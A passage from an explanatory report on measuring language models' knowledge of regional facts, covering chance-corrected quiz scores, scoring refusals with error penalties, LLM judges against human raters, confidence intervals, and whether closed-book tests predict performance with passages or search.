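and solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (acc − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so 25% accuracy implies no knowledge of the answers and 40% implies knowledge of a fifth of them. Models averaged 53% on the French quiz questions, which corrects to (0.53 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 37%. The correction also multiplies gaps between scores by 4/3. Luciole-23B's 89% on questions about France as a whole becomes 85%, and its 65% on Centre-Val de Loire becomes 53%, so the gap grows from 24 points to 32. Context gain grows by the same factor. Recovery share doesn't change, because the correction multiplies both the gain and the closed-book error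 rate by 4/3, so recovery share is the safer measure for comparing multiple-choice tests with open questions.

The formula assumes that a model either has the answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and k will overstate its knowledge. A model that has learned something false can score below chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13% on one group of questions about founding years, which gives k = −16%, a sign of misleading options or a faulty test.

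Refusals break the formula, because a model that declines is not guessing. The corrected score then has to count wrong answers separately:

k = right − wrong × c / (1 − c)

The two formulas give the same result when a model answers every question. In the *CLADE* test, which offered five diseases and an option to decline, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 26.5% of the questions with family-only pages, wrong on 18.1%, and declined the rest. The first formula, which treats refusals as wrong guesses, gives 8%, while the second gives 22%.

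The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the user. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes reporting scores over a range of penalties. For a threshold p, a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p / (1 − p). On average, answering then scores better than refusing only if the model's chance of being right is above p. The table applies this rule to two models from Rayeed and colleagues on the family-only pages.

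| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error cancels a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% | 26.5 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 37.2% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 37.2 | −7.5 |

OLMo 2 is more accurate than Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5 scores higher once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.4 points. Someone asking about an unfamiliar village can rarely spot a wrong answer, which is a reason for a high penalty. At the least, a study should report the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, because passages change all three. For example, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined questions in LOCALBENCH only when they could search.

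Even refusals need careful labelling. *DeclineCraft* (2026) separates answers that decline from answers that deny that the thing exists. The distinction matters for local customs because denying that a festival exists is a factual claim, which may be false. One model labelled all the answers, and two others relabelled a sample of 1,008, agreeing with it on 92.8% and 86.8%. Most of the disagreements concerned answers that declined in one sentence and denied the thing's existence in the next.

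### Word overlap, LLM judges and people

Open questions avoid lucky guesses, but someone has to mark the answers. Libovický and colleagues tested automatic marking methods on CUS-QA by having two native speakers rate each answer. The raters' agreement on correctness had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table shows how closely four measures followed these ratings on the text questions. chrF measures the overlap of short sequences of characters, which helps in languages such as Czech where word endings change. M-Prometheus is a language model trained to mark answers in many languages.

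| | Ranking whole models | Marking single answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF (character overlap) | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| M-Prometheus as judge | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Overlap scores ranked the models fairly well, probably because most answers were short names. They were much less reliable for judging whether a particular answer was right. The correlations for whole models are also weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only five models. With so few, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

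Llama 3.3 70B, acting as the judge, accepted 34% of the answers, and the human raters accepted 33%. They disagreed on about 9% of the answers, but the judge's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The judge wrongly accepted 2% to 3% of the answers in the local languages and 7% to 9% of those in English. This affects any comparison between question languages, as the scores for Llama 3.3 70B's own answers show.

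| Accuracy in the local language minus accuracy in English | Human raters | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Czechia | +6.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Questions about Slovakia | +0.4 points | −3.3 points |
| Questions about Ukraine | +4.1 points | +0.2 points |

Asking in the local language made little difference or lowered scores when the judge graded the answers, but it clearly helped for Czechia and Ukraine when people rated them. The human ratings may exaggerate the benefit for Ukraine, because an answer counted as right only if both raters accepted it, and they agreed less often about the English answers. Even so, a study that compares languages should check its judge separately in each one.

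Overlap scores can also rank two conditions in the wrong order, as they did with the translated Cantonese passages. In da Silva and Eicher's study, automatic scores and human ratings of individual answers had a correlation of only 0.232. But the questions often called for inference and the raters agreed poorly with one another, so the correlation would probably have been low however good the automatic scores were.

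It helps to grade long answers one piece at a time. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran first match each item in a model's list with an item in the reference list, then have a judge compare each pair. They found that judgments of whole lists agreed poorly with human judgments, while the item-by-item score had a correlation of 0.965 with the score based on human grades.

### How much a difference means

A score based on a few hundred questions is an estimate. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

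1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Qwen2.5 72B answered 81.5% of the 178 Bavarian questions correctly when given the Bavarian introduction. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.815 × 0.185 / 178), or 5.7 points, so its accuracy on similar questions is probably between about 76% and 87%. That is precise enough to establish a context gain of 64 points, but not to rank two models 4 points apart. For the 60 questions about the Bavarian-speaking region alone, the margin is about 9 points, and halving it would take four times as many questions.

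The true margin is somewhat wider, because the 178 questions come from only 94 articles, and a model that misreads an article may get every question about it wrong. If a model always got the questions from an article either all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 8 points. To account for this, Da Silva and Eicher resampled whole articles instead of single questions when they calculated their intervals.

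Checks on the judge also need confidence intervals. Pei and colleagues found one mistake in 50 verdicts, which is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.4% to 10%, a range that includes CUS-QA's 9%.

Comparing two conditions on the same questions requires knowing how many answers changed in each direction, which the margin of error for a single score doesn't show. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave nine fewer correct answers out of 294 when the Cantonese introductions were translated. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if those nine were the only answers that changed, but it would easily explain the difference if 29 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which Pandey used, is based on these two counts, so a study has to publish both for readers to judge a small difference.

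The two directions also have different remedies. Pandey adds them up as follows:

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown questions) − (share known × loss on known questions)

Qwen2.5 7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly from memory. With passages that contained the answer, it got 14.6% of the questions it had missed right and 41.6% of those it had known wrong, for a net gain of about 4 points across all questions (11.9 − 7.7). With ordinary search results, the figures were 8.0% and 51.2%, for a net loss of 3 points. Passages changed the model's result on about a fifth of the questions, which can't be seen from the net figures alone. Because of the problems with Pandey's passages, the example is better evidence for the method than for the size of the effect.

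Lucky guesses inflate the losses, as they did in the company study. Asking each question a second time without the passage, in slightly different words, shows how large this effect is. In CUS-QA, rewording the prompt usually changed a model's overall score by only about a point, but individual answers can change more often than the total.

### What each score can predict

On ListQA, Gemma 4 31B overtook two other models when given the source page. The table shows all nine models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested with and without the page, and gives their ranks in brackets.

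| Model | Question alone | With source page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 (1) | 84.7 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0 (2) | 83.0 (2) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 (3) | 75.8 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.4 (4) | 70.6 (6) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 (5) | 80.5 (3) |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 (6) | 63.5 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13.8 (7) | 73.3 (5) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8 (8) | 47.7 (8) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 (9) | 37.6 (9) |

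Across all nine models, the closed-book and context-supplied rankings have a correlation of 0.88, so closed-book accuracy is a fair guide to context-supplied accuracy when the models differ greatly in strength, but a poor one for choosing among similar models. The correlation among the five models in the middle is only 0.30, and Gemma 4 31B and Magistral Small, almost tied from memory, score 17 points apart when given the passage.

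A score with the source page measures how well a model arranges facts as well as how well it finds them. Some ListQA questions ask for details about each item in a list, such as who received an award and whether they won. With the page, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3 points lower on these questions than on plain lists, while Ministral 3 3B scored 15 points lower. The smaller model had trouble arranging the facts even though the page supplied them.

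Accuracy with a supplied passage poorly predicts how well a system searches for itself. When Lu and colleagues supplied all the translated evidence, gpt-oss-120b answered 85% of the questions, but it answered only 15% when it had to find that evidence. *IRB* likewise found that strong models did well when the search returned every needed document and much worse when it did not. A model may also ignore what it finds. Within three steps of retrieving supporting documents, the search agents in *LiveBrowseComp* had used fewer than a third of them. Cheng and colleagues advise reading their scores for memory, search and reading separately, although their main ranking averages them. For someone choosing a model to answer questions from a town archive, the most relevant test is to run the whole system on that archive.

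### Are closed-book tests of regional facts worth running?

If a good passage fixes most failures, one could argue that developers should leave regional facts to retrieval and stop testing for them. Retrieval lets an archive correct an error without retraining a model, and it gives readers a source to check. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes this idea furthest, with small models trained on text stripped of identifying names. One with 1.7 billion parameters answered 1.8% of the SQuAD questions from memory, compared with 33.4% for its ordinary counterpart. When given a passage, such models had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy than ordinary models, 9.1 points compared with 12.8. A closed-book test would rank them last, although they might suit an archive well.

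Libovický and colleagues disagree. They accept that a model could rely on outside sources for such specific facts, but they believe that broad factual knowledge makes it better at searching and at interpreting what it finds. Some evidence fits this view. More than half of the search agents' queries in *LiveBrowseComp* started from the models' own ideas, so a model with no ideas about a region has little to base its queries on. Knowledge also seems to help a model judge a source, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a false sentence less often when the subject was well known. To explain one result, *Search From the Start* (2026) suggests that stored knowledge may help larger models write better queries, but it did not test this.

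Knowing more does not guarantee better searching, however. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% of the questions without tools and gained 49.4 points from searching, while MiniMax M2.5 started at 44.5% and gained 28.5. The two finished about 3 points apart. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a knowledgeable model can end up using search only to confirm its guesses.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Finding out who sang a particular Czech song requires some knowledge of Czech music, its names and where people write about it, but not the answer itself. A closed-book test is much more useful when its questions sample that background than when they are treated as a list of facts every model should store. To check whether the background improves searching, researchers could give a model extra training on texts about one region, leaving out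 the facts in the test, and measure whether it then finds those facts more often.
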